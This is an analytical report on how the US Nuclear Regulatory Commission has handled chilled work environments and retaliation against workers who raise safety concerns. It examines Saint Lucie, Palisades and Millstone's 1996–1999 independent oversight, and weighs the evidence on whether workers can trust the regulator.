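The NRC says it will "typically" issue a chilling effect letter when it concludes that an environment is chilled and needs correction. It sent no such letter to Saint Lucie in 2024, even though most of the operators it spoke to distrusted their chain of command. It relied on more inspections instead. In December, inspectors reviewed what the company had done about the operations department. In March 2025 they returned, read two independent safety culture assessments from November and February, and held 23 interviews with 29 people.

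The NRC doesn't explain in its annual report why there was no letter. The company may have acted quickly enough to make one unnecessary. Inspections also have an advantage over correspondence, because the NRC hears from workers directly rather than relying on the company's description of them.

Still, the operators would have learned from a letter that the NRC believed them and expected their managers to respond, which they could not tell from the failed discrimination claims at the plant. The NRC sent Palisades a letter over two support departments at a reactor that was not running, which makes it harder to explain why Saint Lucie did not get one.

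A letter from the NRC doesn't guarantee that a utility will fix a chilled environment. In 2016, the NRC sent one about the Watts Bar plant to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned utility that runs it. The following year, the Chattanooga television station WRCB reported that TVA had failed to correct the chilled environment adequately. The plant's high allegation counts in 2018 and 2019 fit that report, although the original chill may not have caused them.

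Comparing the two plants can't establish whether letters work. Watts Bar may have received a letter because its problem was worse or its managers were slower to act, and either would also make the problem harder to fix. At Saint Lucie, the NRC went back to the affected department within months and asked people again, which is still worth copying after a letter.

### Security officers at Palisades, 2014

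Palisades had a history of poor communication under its previous owner, Entergy. According to The National, a 2012 NRC report warned that people at the plant often dismissed safety concerns. An outside review also found "a lack of accountability at all levels". Entergy overhauled its internal communication after a series of safety-related issues in 2011 and 2012.

By 2014, some parts of the plant had improved. But 29 security officers told the NRC they were not comfortable raising safety concerns because they feared their supervisors would retaliate, according to Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulators flag concerns over safety culture among security officers at Palisades*. The company would not disclose the size of the security force, so the public couldn't tell what share of the officers this was, but 29 was too many to dismiss as a personal dispute. An NRC spokeswoman said a poor safety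 culture was "not a (regulatory) violation", and the agency took no enforcement action over it.

The company presented its plan at a public meeting, where an Entergy director, Otto Gustafson, described a "fundamental" communications problem in the security department. He said the company did not dismiss anyone for raising concerns, though officers perceived that it did. Three former security employees then disagreed with him in front of the regulators, according to Michigan Public's *Former Palisades workers claim retaliation for raising concerns*. Chris Malich, who had resigned, said managers kept promising change but things stayed the same. Chris Mikusko, who had worked there for 28 years, said all four security teams had told the site's top manager about a chilled environment and nothing happened.

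The accusers were in a dispute with their former employer, and some may have been wrong about why they or their colleagues had lost their jobs. The NRC later found no discrimination against one former security officer who said that supervisors had retaliated against her (Smith, 2015). That finding covered only her claim, not whether other officers were afraid, and the NRC had not yet finished reviewing the wider environment. The Missouri investigators had rejected an individual claim but still confirmed that the workplace was chilled.

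Kenneth O'Brien, an NRC official at the meeting, said the NRC would have expected the plant's own corrective action program to find the continuing problem before inspectors arrived. The company should have been looking for it after the earlier overhaul.

### Palisades again, October 2026

Holtec bought Palisades after Entergy shut the plant in 2022. On 13 October 2026, the NRC told Holtec in a letter, announced in the news release *NRC Issues Chilling Effect Letter to Holtec* (NRC, 2026), that Palisades had a chilled work environment in two departments. These were supply chain, which buys parts and services, and quality assurance, which checks that parts and work meet requirements. Neither department was involved in the security officers' earlier problem, and there is no evidence that the 2026 problem was a continuation of it.

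The NRC also wrote in the letter that the inspectors had found no violations and had concluded that most people at the plant felt free to raise nuclear safety concerns. It said that safeguards such as independent verification, supervisory oversight and cooperation between departments would protect the plant, and that it was confident the problem would not adversely affect the restart.

This reassurance is less convincing for these two departments than for most others. Suppose a buyer notices that a supplier's certificate for a valve looks wrong but doesn't want to delay the restart by saying so. Quality assurance should catch the mistake, but if its staff are also reluctant to object, both checks on the valve could fail for the same reason. Supervisory oversight won't help much if the supervisors are the people employees fear. The NRC may have had good evidence that other safeguards would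 work, but a chill in quality assurance weakens one of the checks a plant relies on when somebody else stays silent.

The NRC asked Holtec to tell the workforce about the letter and to have an independent organization with nuclear experience evaluate the environment. Evaluators had to interview or survey enough people, from a wide enough range of jobs, to support "meaningful conclusions". After Saint Lucie, this is a sensible demand. Holtec had 30 days, until 12 November, to send a plan that covered:

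- immediate steps to maintain acceptable performance during the evaluation;
- the evaluators' independence from the departments affected;
- the possibility of similar problems elsewhere at the plant;
- corrective actions and how Holtec would measure their effect;
- the effectiveness of the corrective action program and the ECP.

The third item matters because of an incident in February, when sensors picked up elevated airborne radiation in a work area on two days and staff did not take all the required precautions. On several occasions, work met the criteria for stopping but nobody wrote a condition report, the plant's record of a problem, according to Michigan Public's *Federal inspectors say Palisades failed to follow regulations on radiation exposure* (2026). The NRC has not linked this to the chill. Staff may have been careless or misunderstood the rules, but they may also have thought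 reporting was unwelcome, so the evaluators should ask them why they didn't write any reports.

### "More than half" of two departments

Arnie Gundersen, a nuclear engineer who advises the campaign group Don't Waste Michigan, made the finding sound more serious. He told The National that more than half of the staff in quality assurance and procurement felt management would fire them if they raised concerns. In *An Open Letter to the US Congress on the Current Crisis*, Gundersen (2026) repeated that the NRC had found that a majority of staff in the two departments feared retribution.

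The NRC's letter contains no such figure. It refers to "indications" that employees in the two departments are hesitant to use at least some of the available channels for fear of retaliation. This is weaker than saying most of them expect to be fired. An employee who would tell a supervisor about a faulty part but is afraid to go to the ECP would still fit the NRC's description. When The National asked about the criticism, an NRC spokesperson repeated that the finding was limited to two departments and involved no violations.

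Gundersen may still be right about the majority. The NRC's statement that most people at Palisades felt free to speak covers the whole plant, where Holtec says more than 1,000 people work. That statement could be true even if everyone in two small departments were afraid to speak. But Gundersen cites no document for his figure, and the letter doesn't support it.

He also wrote that this was only the third such finding in ten years. He doesn't list the other two, and the total depends on what he counts. The NRC confirmed a chilled environment at Saint Lucie but sent no letter, so a count of letters would omit it. A small total also doesn't show that chilled workplaces are rare, because inspectors might miss one if they interview only a few people per department.

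### Repair or better-managed appearances

Holtec submitted its plan after the October letter. It had held town hall meetings for the two departments, put up posters encouraging workers to report concerns, and sent out video and audio messages from senior staff, according to Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns*. An assessment team will interview workers in December, report in January and follow up with workers in February.

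The meetings and posters could help if employees have misunderstood their managers. In a letter with the plan, Holtec's chief nuclear officer, Fadi Diya, acknowledged that employees might hold back because of "a perceived fear of retaliation". Gustafson had also described a problem of perception in 2014. But if employees have seen a manager punish somebody, a poster inviting them to speak up may make them more cynical. The company can't know whether better communication would solve the problem until it finds out what employees saw.

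The interview rules are more promising. Plant staff can help with scheduling and records, but they can't control who is interviewed, sit in on confidential interviews or change the findings. These rules address an obvious weakness in a company's review of itself. The plan is less clear about who the evaluators are. They must be independent of the affected departments and of the decisions under review, but that requirement by itself would allow Holtec to use its own employees from elsewhere in the company. The NRC asked for an independent organization, which frightened employees are more likely to trust.

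The most direct evidence of repair is a change in the same department's answers to the same questions. At Saint Lucie in March 2025, most of the 29 people inspectors heard from worked in operations, so at least 15 did. If half the operators had still been unwilling to use their chain of command, 15 random interviews would almost certainly have revealed it. If only a tenth were still unwilling, 15 interviews would have missed them all about one time in five. The interviews are therefore good evidence against a chill as broad as the one in 2024, but weaker evidence that nobody was still afraid. The NRC also reported only that it found no *new* safety culture issues. Publishing the share of operators who would now take a concern to their managers would be more informative.

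Survey answers can improve because the most worried employees have left, even if no manager behaves differently. Malich had left Palisades by the time he spoke, and Mikusko believed that nothing had come of years of complaints. Evaluators should therefore interview people who have recently left or moved to another department, and compare their answers with those of the people who remain.

Behaviour is harder to fake than attitudes. During a real recovery in quality assurance at Palisades, staff should record more doubtful parts and incomplete paperwork, at least at first, and some of these reports should delay work. Managers should accept the delays and tell the people who reported the problems what happened. An increase in reports alone wouldn't prove a recovery, because a manager can ask everyone to submit one a month. Evaluators would need to read a sample and check whether it includes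 problems that were inconvenient for the company.

O'Brien's 2014 complaint suggests another test of the company's system. The system is working if, the next time people in a department stop raising concerns, employees or the company's own reviewers notice and managers act before the NRC arrives. The 2026 inspection found that Palisades had the information but had not used it successfully.

Improvements also have to last. The Missouri reactor relapsed within about six years of its first violations, and Watts Bar had not recovered a year after its letter. The February follow-up at Palisades will come only a month after the evaluators' report. A source close to Holtec told The National that the company hoped to have the plant running by March 2027. If both dates hold, the evaluators will finish when the pressure to restart is greatest, and before anyone can know how managers treat people who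 cause delays. The NRC should interview staff in the two departments again after the restart, and ask whether anyone delayed a part or a job in the final weeks before it and what happened to them.

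## Repairing Millstone under an independent overseer, 1996 to 1999

The NRC sent a letter asking for an independent evaluation of Palisades. Thirty years earlier, it had issued an order at Millstone, and Northeast Utilities could not restart any of the plant's three reactors until the company complied.

The order of 24 October 1996 gave the company 60 days to write and start carrying out a comprehensive plan for resolving employees' safety concerns and preventing discrimination. The company also had to hire an independent third party to oversee the plan, and the NRC had to approve both the overseer and its methods. The overseer would stay until the company's performance showed that it had corrected the problems that led to the order. The NRC expected to reconsider the need for oversight 12 to 24 months after the plan took effect.

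Unlike the earlier auditors, the overseer would report to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least once a quarter, and the company had to respond to every recommendation. The overseer's staff could go anywhere on the site once they met the normal access requirements. They could watch the company at work, audit its handling of concerns and investigate alleged retaliation themselves.

The NRC did not want the overseer to replace the existing channels for raising safety concerns. If a worker brought it a concern, the overseer had to encourage the worker to tell the company or, failing that, the NRC. If the worker refused both, the overseer had to forward the concern to the NRC. It could keep the worker's name from the company but not from the NRC.

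### Choosing Little Harbor Consultants

Northeast Utilities nominated its own overseer, Little Harbor Consultants, in December 1996. Because the company would also be paying Little Harbor, the NRC needed some assurance that the firm would be critical. The order already excluded anyone who had worked on the Millstone activities under review. The NRC also read the team members' résumés and interviewed each of them by telephone, according to *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), the staff paper that supported the first restart. Both companies had to certify under oath that Little Harbor and its people were financially independent of Northeast Utilities.

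The contract also barred Little Harbor from working at any Northeast Utilities plant for 12 months after the order ended, so that the firm couldn't hope to win more business with flattering reports.

The team leader, John Beck, had chaired the senior group behind an earlier outside review of the Comanche Peak plant in Texas. Another member had coordinated a concerns program at a different nuclear plant, and a third was a lawyer who specialized in wrongful dismissal and discrimination. The team started work in the spring of 1997, at the risk of having to redo it. The NRC approved the team's oversight plan on 14 July, almost nine months after the order.

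When an NRC team checked the overseer's work in December 1997 and January 1998, it found that Little Harbor was not formally tracking the company's responses to its recommendations and had not yet evaluated some parts of the recovery program. Little Harbor's first quarterly report mostly referred readers to presentation slides. Little Harbor corrected these problems, and the NRC gained high confidence in the overseer's conclusions.

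By April 1998 Little Harbor had made about 111 recommendations at public meetings. It had fully accepted the company's response to 43 of them and accepted another 24 but wanted to keep monitoring the results. It still had to evaluate 40 responses, and four recommendations had no response yet. Little Harbor judged the company ready for restart that month, with fewer than four in ten of its recommendations fully settled. Many of the recommendations may have been minor, but the totals don't show that.

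The ban on later work did not last. In December 1998 the company said it wanted to keep Little Harbor as a consultant after the order ended. NRC staff did not object, because they considered the firm suitably critical and local people trusted it (Travers, 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's*). This was probably harmless at Millstone, since Little Harbor had already done most of its work under the ban. But the next overseer with such a clause will know that the NRC may waive it.

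### New managers under Bruce Kenyon

Bruce Kenyon took over the company's nuclear business in late 1996. He had begun his civilian nuclear career there, when it was one of the industry's leading operators, and had since run plants elsewhere. Nuclear Engineering International reported that he found low standards, poorly maintained equipment and badly damaged relations between employees and managers. He rejected the common explanation, which blamed cost cutting. He said Millstone's resources were in line with the rest of the industry but its leaders had used them inefficiently.

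Kenyon asked other utilities to lend him managers. Virginia Power sent a team to lead the recovery of Unit 2, PECO Energy took Unit 3, and Carolina Power & Light took Unit 1. The borrowed managers had no part in Millstone's old disputes and had employers to return to, so they probably found it easier than the old managers to admit that an engineer had been right. They were meant to stay only temporarily, and they also had to train permanent successors.

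A task force of volunteers, including contractors and union members, designed the new approach to concerns and produced more than 130 action items. The employee concerns program (ECP) grew from three or four full-time people to about 25. A separate panel of employees monitored the ECP and surveyed about 300 people each quarter, and the restart required the panel's approval. The company also trained its managers in the NRC's rule against retaliation after concluding that they didn't know what it required.

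Employees rated their managers from 1 to 8, and managers who scored below 4 had to work on improving. This gave workers some influence over supervisors, which they had lacked in the 1993 reorganization.

The company was slow to staff these plans. The employee panel didn't have enough full-time members until October 1997. Callan reported that the company had no formal organization for its safety-conscious work environment until that December, and had left related jobs unfilled.

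### The firings of 1997

In the summer of 1997, two contract workers in the motor-operated valve department questioned whether the program's manual was adequate, and they lost their jobs. Their supervisor had recommended the firings and the department's manager had supported him; the supervisor and manager were also contractors. The NRC (1999) found that a recovery officer, one of the senior managers responsible for repairing the plant, raised no objection. The contracts and legal departments reviewed the decision and didn't question it either.

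The company and Little Harbor each investigated and concluded that the workers had lost their jobs after raising concerns. The company then reversed the firings and offered to reinstate both men. This was a great improvement on its earlier practice of usually denying retaliation for years. But it recognized the problem only after the workers had been fired and their colleagues had seen it happen.

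The NRC proposed an $88,000 fine on 9 March 1999. It acknowledged that the company had identified and corrected the violation, but considered a penalty justified because senior managers had been slow to notice signs of retaliation and the company had not trained its contractor supervisors in the employee protection rule, even though the order had been in force since the previous autumn. Callan had described the company's response as prompt, which is consistent with the NRC's account if managers acted quickly once they understood what had happened.

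Two more disputes arose in the same period. In July 1997, discipline in the training department led to claims of discrimination and a chilling effect. A few months later, the company removed a maintenance manager while NRC evaluators were on site, and some of his staff questioned the decision.

In response to the summer's incidents, the company set up an Executive Review Board to review serious discipline and many contractor layoffs before they took effect. The board had to consider whether an action might be retaliation and whether it might frighten other workers even if it wasn't. In 1998 it handled more than 734 cases, or about two a day.

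In the NRC's *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight of Millstone Station's Employee Concerns* (1999), NRC chairman Shirley Jackson asked whether the board ever changed anything. John Carlin, the vice president who chaired the board, gave an example from that week. A contract manager had ignored the established process when choosing who would leave a project, so the board made the responsible managers reconsider the layoffs. The board achieved more in this case than the company's review of the 1996 layoffs did, but one example doesn't show how often it overruled managers.

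### Four tests for restart

The company proposed four criteria for judging its recovery:

- Employees are willing to raise concerns.
- Managers evaluate, prioritize and resolve employees' issues effectively.
- The ECP deals effectively with issues that other channels have not resolved.
- Line managers find and repair areas where the work environment is weak.

Little Harbor divided its own 12 attributes of a strong safety culture among these criteria. It graded each from red, for a significant weakness, to green, for world class, with three shades of yellow between them. Red and the lowest yellow were not good enough for restart. On 7 April 1998 it reported that all four criteria had reached an acceptable level.

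The grades drew on program audits, investigations of particular incidents, and structured interviews with 239 people in mid-1997 and 298 in February 1998. The firm chose interviewees from every work group and department, which made the interviews a sound basis for judging the whole site.

The main figures come from Callan's paper and the company's presentation in January 1999.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
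|---|---|---|
| Employees' rating of managers, out of 8 | 4.71 in November 1996 | 5.80 in November 1997 |
| Concerns raised inside the company | 96 in 1996 | 199 in 1997 |
| Allegations sent to the NRC | 71 in 1996 | 74 in 1997 |
| Average age of concerns under investigation | More than 50 days in early 1998 | Fewer than 32 days in late 1998 |
| Trouble spots still open | 33 in mid-1997 | 9 in March 1998 |

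### More concerns inside, no fewer outside

The number of concerns raised internally doubled in 1997, and the company substantiated about 55 percent of them in both years. The stable rate suggests that many of the additional concerns had merit, because it should have dropped if employees had been filing more trivial complaints to satisfy their managers. Some of the increase may have come from the larger staff recording matters that the old program would have missed.

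Allegations to the NRC about Millstone did not fall in 1997, when the plant's 74 were the most of any nuclear plant. If workers had only switched from reporting to the NRC to reporting to the company, allegations to the NRC would have fallen. More likely, some people who had previously said nothing began to speak up.

The NRC did not treat the 74 allegations as a sign of failure, because managers were urging employees to report concerns and other recovering plants had also kept producing many allegations. It gave more weight to the number of concerns the company received internally for each allegation made to the NRC. That ratio rose from about 1.4 in 1996 to 2.7 in 1997. In January and February 1998, the company received 47 concerns and the NRC received ten allegations. Travers later reported that allegations fell substantially in the last months of 1998.

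By then, employees' survey answers were also favourable. The company reported that 96 percent of respondents believed their immediate supervisor wanted to hear their safety concerns. In another survey, 89 percent said they would take a concern to their leaders. About 83 percent of people who had used the ECP said they would use it again. That figure had barely changed during the year, even though investigations had become faster.

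### Two figures that needed explaining

A trouble spot, which the company first called a focus area, was a group or event where people were unable or unwilling to raise or resolve issues. The number of trouble spots fell from 33 to nine, but the company had stopped listing an area if it caught the problem early and had begun to deal with it. NRC staff accepted this policy but warned that the number might no longer be a useful measure.

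In January 1999 the company said it had identified 54 such areas and resolved 47. It had finished its planned actions in five of the remaining seven but was still checking whether they had worked. The last two depended on particular leaders, and Carlin expected a reorganization to move those leaders. The company was also reviewing nine more areas after its latest survey, so more than seven groups may have been troubled.

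Requests for confidentiality had meanwhile increased slightly. Jackson asked why more employees wanted their names protected if they trusted their leaders as much as the surveys suggested. Carlin blamed the reorganization, which was reducing the number of managers from about 126 to 58. He said people who had not been selected for a job wanted privacy. Dave Amerine, another vice president, said that employees were moving from anonymous complaints to confidential ones and that this showed confidence in the system.

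Carlin's explanation is better, because concerns about the reorganization had risen in December. Amerine may have been right about the shift, but the company's graph combined anonymous and confidential concerns, so a shift between them wouldn't have increased the total. Jackson told the company to keep watching the figure. This was a useful challenge, because a worker may be willing to report a faulty pump openly but still be afraid to criticize the manager who decides on his job.

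### Restart, and the end of the order

In May 1998 the commissioners agreed that the company had improved its ECP and work environment enough to support restarting Unit 3, according to the NRC's *Commission Concurs with Staff on Three Millstone Restart Issues* (1998). They authorized the restart on 15 June, after a review of other matters. The reactor started in July, about 27 months after it shut down. Little Harbor had to stay until the commissioners decided it was no longer needed.

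NRC staff visited about every three weeks and carried out two longer evaluations. In August they identified eight matters to follow up, including the reorganization and the plans for oversight after Little Harbor left. In October they found adequate progress overall, but they could not judge one matter, a transfer of some ECP work to human resources, because the company had not done enough on it.

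In January 1999, Travers recommended ending the order. He wrote that most employees were willing to raise concerns and that the company had maintained its improvements with little help from Little Harbor. He also acknowledged "some fragility" in the programs and recommended further inspections, along with the independent audits the company had promised.

The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999) shows that four commissioners agreed to lift the order. Commissioner Greta Dicus wanted to give the company a chance to demonstrate its commitment. Jackson disapproved in part, pointing out that the staff's recommendation relied partly on audits that the company would no longer have to carry out. She wanted the NRC to require these audits, through a modified order or a licence amendment, until it had decided whether Unit 2 could restart and the company had completed its reorganization.

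Jackson had the stronger argument. Northeast Utilities had already promised the audits, so making them binding would have added little burden, and its record was a reason to treat its promises with more caution than usual. The majority could still reasonably say that the company had met the order's conditions and that a regulator should let a company regain its independence.

The NRC recorded its decision to end the oversight on 9 March 1999, the same day it announced the proposed fine for the 1997 firings. Travers had told the commission that the enforcement case was pending and that the staff expected to issue the result only after the commissioners had considered his recommendation. Employees therefore learned of the fine only when the NRC had already made its decision, which can't have helped them trust it. The timing doesn't make the decision wrong, because the company had already reversed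 the firings and the commissioners knew of the case.

In April the NRC cited the company for three violations in the older cases from 1993 and 1995 (NRC 1999). It also cited a former vice president, the most senior official involved, and reprimanded four other managers. It imposed no fine because the company had since made extensive corrections. Waiving the fine in the valve workers' case would have been harder to justify, because the company had fired them while under orders to prevent retaliation.

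Unit 2 restarted in May 1999, after more than three years out of service. Northeast Utilities decided for economic reasons to decommission Unit 1.

### What made the company change

The company's strongest reason to change was probably financial. Years of audits had not been enough to change it, and the fines for retaliation were small. The program to bring Units 2 and 3 back into line with their approved designs cost more than $500 million, over 5,000 times the fine for the valve case. The program had little to do with employee concerns, but its cost shows how much the company was prepared to spend to restart its reactors. Once the NRC made better treatment of employees a condition of restart, managers could no longer put off improving it.

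Shutting down the reactors was not enough to repair Millstone. All three had been idle since at least March 1996, yet in July the company's own team still found weak leadership. A long shutdown can also make workers less willing to report problems, because each new one may delay the restart. The valve workers lost their jobs during such a shutdown.

The new managers probably did most of the practical work of repairing Millstone. Employees' ratings of their leaders rose by almost a full point between November 1996 and June 1997, but only another tenth of a point by November 1997. Most of that improvement came before Little Harbor had an approved oversight plan, so Little Harbor can't take much credit for it. Some of the improvement may have been relief that the old managers had gone.

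But those ratings also show why the company needed an overseer. In July 1997, a month after the improved score, Little Harbor reported that the ECP's staff were not following their own manual, that the program resolved concerns inconsistently and that some employees had lost confidence in it. The firings and the dispute in the training department happened at about the same time. With only its own survey, the company could have concluded that it had nearly fixed the problem. Little Harbor's investigation also gave the fired workers' colleagues an account of the firings from someone other than their employer.

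The three influences overlapped, so nobody can measure their effects separately. Most likely, the cost of the shutdown made the company willing to change, Kenyon's managers made most of the changes, and Little Harbor found where those changes were not working. An overseer with the same access but no influence over the restart decision might have produced another series of accurate reports that managers ignored.

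When the commissioners lifted the order, the company still needed their permission to restart Unit 2. All the evidence of sustained improvement therefore came from a period when the company had a strong financial reason to behave well. The period after May 1999 was a harder test because it had no idle reactor left to restart. The NRC continued to inspect the work environment, and Little Harbor returned to audit it.

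## Whether workers can trust the regulator

Most plants have never had an independent overseer like Little Harbor, so the NRC is the main outside option for a worker who has given up on the company. She has to trust it to protect her and to act on what she tells it. Workers at Millstone doubted that it would do either, and the NRC's own reviewers agreed with them on several points.

### New London, October 1993

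In July 1993 the NRC formed a team to reassess how it protected people who brought it allegations. The team held a public meeting in New London, near Millstone, on 7 October. The transcript, the NRC's *Review Team for Reassessment of the NRC's Handling of Retaliation Allegations* (1993), shows that chairman James Lieberman told the audience the team considered speaking there a protected activity. Paul Blanch, the engineer who had pursued the faulty transmitters, was not reassured. He said Northeast Utilities' legal department had warned his attorney that it would challenge him over his contract if he said anything provocative. He also doubted that the NRC's rule covered former employees.

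James DelaCruz, an electrical general foreman for a Millstone subcontractor, said he lost his job in September 1987 after questioning plant procedures, and that the NRC later substantiated the violations. But he had relied on his union and missed the Labor Department's deadline, which was then 30 days. In 1989 he was offered $15,000 to settle, on condition that he never work for Northeast Utilities again. He refused, and six years after losing his job he was still waiting for a trial.

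Other speakers said the NRC itself exposed people. Jane Fleming spoke for the National Nuclear Safety Network, a coalition that included whistleblowers and safety groups. She complained of "fingerprinting", in which the NRC withholds a worker's name but gives the company enough detail to identify them. She believed NRC staff sometimes did this on purpose.

The speakers also accused the agency of doing very little. Fleming said that only seven of 609 retaliation complaints had led to enforcement. Blanch said the NRC never investigated 95 percent of cases. Another speaker said 548 complaints were never investigated, which is 90 percent if he was also counting from 609. By then, Blanch was advising people who approached him to "shut your mouth and collect your paycheck".

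These speakers chose to attend and several were in legal disputes, so they may not have been typical of people who had contacted the NRC. The Labor Department process was also less hopeless than Blanch's term "black hole" suggests. The team later counted 196 complaints to the department from 1990 to 1992, of which 76 had ended in a settlement or a finding of discrimination at the latest stage reached. But a settlement doesn't establish that the worker was right, and it may come only after years of expense.

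The Inspector General, the NRC's internal watchdog, agreed with the speakers on the main point. That summer his office had found that the NRC's process did not adequately protect people who reported safety concerns. The agency usually waited for the Labor Department to decide a case, and workers could take this to mean that retaliation was a low priority. Some NRC staff also told his office that the agency didn't routinely check how companies responded to chilling effect letters.

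Northeast Utilities took the opposite view the next morning. Stephen Scace, the vice president in charge of Millstone, urged the team not to overhaul the process, according to the NRC's transcript. He cited a June 1993 NRC report that found employees "overwhelmingly confident" that they could resolve safety concerns through their managers. Five months after that report, the company demoted the two supervisors who had been in disputes over safety. The employees the NRC interviewed may have been confident, or they may not have wanted to tell a stranger otherwise.

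### The team's 47 recommendations

Lieberman, Greeves and colleagues (1994) concluded in *Reassessment of the NRC's Program for Protecting Allegers Against Retaliation* that the NRC had not done enough within its authority to make workers feel free to raise concerns. This was a frank verdict from a team made up entirely of NRC officials. Lieberman ran the Office of Enforcement and another member, Ben Hayes, ran the Office of Investigations, so both were reviewing complaints about their own offices. The team met with members of Fleming's network, which had asked to help write the findings, but did not add them to the team.

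The team found that workers often misunderstood the word "protection". The law made retaliation illegal, but it did not guarantee that the NRC would investigate every claim or that the Labor Department would defend a worker in court if the employer contested the department's finding. The team recommended a brochure explaining these limits, though it admitted that an accurate description of the process might discourage people from using it.

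NRC (1999) counted 47 recommendations. In March 1994 the agency's executive director accepted most of those on handling allegations (Taylor, 1994, *Response to the Report of the Review Team*). The table gives his answers to seven that affected workers most directly.

| Recommendation | Management's answer |
|---|---|
| A policy statement on employees' freedom to raise concerns | Accepted |
| A full-time senior official to oversee allegations | Accepted |
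| Fixed times for reporting back to workers | Accepted |
| Clearer criteria for referring concerns to companies | Accepted |
| A survey of whether workers feel free to speak | Deferred for six months |
| A feedback form for workers when a case closes | Options to be studied |
| Published allegation counts for each reactor site | Rejected |

Taylor thought analysing trends internally would be more useful than publishing raw counts. The NRC has since reversed the decision not to publish them. Without the monthly tables, outsiders could not have noticed the increase at Saint Lucie or the long silence at Seabrook.

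The deferred survey might have addressed the weakness in the 1993 interviews. The team had commissioned advice from the Battelle research centre, which recommended a questionnaire that the NRC could use at any plant. Comparing the answers could have shown which departments differed from the rest. Taylor deferred the survey because NRC staff disagreed about how much it would add.

Some of the accepted changes took effect. The NRC issued the policy statement in 1996. It also created the senior post, according to a 1997 report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. Edward Baker held the post and was reporting on the program in 1996, according to the NRC. The current directive also sets times for writing to workers. These changes made the process more predictable, but the agency still prefers to send many concerns to the company, one of the practices workers had objected to.

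Trust was slower to improve. Years later, POGO told the NRC that many of its sources did not trust the agency to keep their identities secret, and that some never heard back about their allegations. POGO gave no figures in this passage, and many people who go to a watchdog group are probably dissatisfied with the regulator. Even so, people had made the same two complaints to the team in 1993.

### What the Inspector General found about Millstone

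George Galatis's petition about the spent fuel pool led the Inspector General to examine the NRC's own conduct at Millstone. According to the NRC, its chairman, Shirley Jackson, summarized the findings in a letter to a Connecticut senator on 30 November 1995. Regional staff had known that Unit 1 was moving its entire core into the pool, but they said they hadn't realized that this conflicted with the normal procedure in the plant's safety report. Headquarters staff had missed opportunities to evaluate the practice. The Inspector General found no evidence that NRC staff had conspired with the company to cover anything up.

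Galatis had therefore spent more than three years pressing the company about a practice the regulator already knew about. He had noticed that the practice did not match the plant's own safety analysis, but NRC staff said they had missed this. The Inspector General also found that the resident inspectors, who work at the plant full time, had received no plant-specific briefings, so an engineer who took a technical concern to them could not assume they knew the relevant documents.

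Lochbaum (2017) described the agency's attitude as "no blood, no foul" in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists. He wrote that the NRC had known about the unsafe refuelling and tolerated it. Jackson's letter supports a narrower criticism, that NRC staff knew what the plant was doing but failed to check whether it was allowed.

Jackson wrote that the NRC should have paid attention sooner, and ordered a review of the lessons. The acting Inspector General presented his findings at a public meeting on 5 December (NRC, 1996). His final report, which the NRC lists as *NRC Failure to Adequately Regulate – Millstone Unit 1*, followed on 21 December. It gave workers some evidence that the NRC had an internal watchdog willing to criticize it, although the criticism came only after Galatis had gone public.

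The Inspector General reported on Millstone again on 31 December 1998, covering three NRC investigations into alleged retaliation. Jackson then had an independent team re-examine those cases, according to the NRC's *Report of Review of Allegations in NRC Office of Investigations*. That team found discrimination against the two demoted supervisors, but its finding came more than five years after they lost their posts. By then, a colleague waiting to see whether the agency would act could have changed jobs or retired.

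### Fear inside the NRC

NRC employees can also formally disagree with their managers. A technical reviewer can refuse to sign a document (non-concurrence) or challenge a final decision by filing a differing professional opinion. Lochbaum reports that in 2013, 53 percent of NRC staff said their co-workers would not use non-concurrence to raise a concern. He compared the agency's staff surveys with figures from plants where the NRC had intervened.

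| Workforce | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Millstone, 1997 | They knew co-workers who would not take concerns to the ECP | 11% |
| Davis-Besse, 2003 | They could not raise concerns without fear of retaliation | 7% |
| San Onofre, 2010 | Managers would retaliate against people who went to the NRC | Nearly 25% of those interviewed |
| NRC, 2010 | They could not disclose a suspected legal violation without fear of reprisal | 8% |
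| NRC, 2015 | The same | 13% |

An internal NRC study added to this evidence in January 2018. Its author, Renee Pedersen, had managed both of the programs for dissenting staff. The Union of Concerned Scientists obtained a redacted copy under freedom of information law and an unredacted page from a confidential source. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, reported these results from a 2015 survey:

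- 64 percent of employees believed that people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal.
- 68 percent said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation.
- 77 percent said it was safe to speak up in the NRC.
- 20 percent had heard of someone in the past year who met a negative reaction after raising a differing view.

Pedersen also found that there may have been five reports of reprisal in three years. In a later survey of people who had filed differing professional opinions, every respondent reported negative consequences, though Lochbaum acknowledged that there may have been only one respondent.

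He concluded that the NRC had a chilled work environment by its own definition, which requires only that the problem affect several people or groups. He was probably right, but most organizations with thousands of employees would meet that definition, and a department where most people are afraid is a more serious problem than a few frightened people across an agency. The survey comparison is also rough, because the questions differed and the NRC had other grounds for intervening at some plants, such as a rise in allegations. The 36 percent who did not agree with the statement about the chain of command may include people who answered neutrally.

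The increase from 8 to 13 percent is more worrying because it comes from asking the same question repeatedly. Other results were more favourable, and Lochbaum wrote in 2018 that the surveys suggested some improvement over time.

The NRC did not accept his label. A spokesman told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that the study had found "opportunities to improve the environment for raising issues". He said the agency had redacted some results to protect the privacy of a small group who had answered in confidence. In June 2018 the NRC told staff to carry out more than half a dozen recommendations, and its executive director asked for a plan for neutral fact-finding in cases where employees alleged retaliation.

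The NRC's internal problems could affect plant workers even if they have never heard of the study. Suppose an inspector thinks a company's answer to a worker's concern is inadequate, but her manager wants to close the case. If she expects to be punished for disagreeing, she may say nothing, and the worker may get a letter saying that the NRC is satisfied. The study doesn't show that these problems discourage workers from taking concerns to the agency.

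### Fewer people and fewer inspection hours

The NRC has been under new pressure since May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300. The order requires the agency to reorganize in consultation with DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, and to expand its capacity to license new reactors, according to the Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*. In June, Trump dismissed NRC Commissioner Christopher Hanson before his term ended. The agency has also lost staff, and a proposed change to its oversight of plants would cut inspection hours by about 40 percent.

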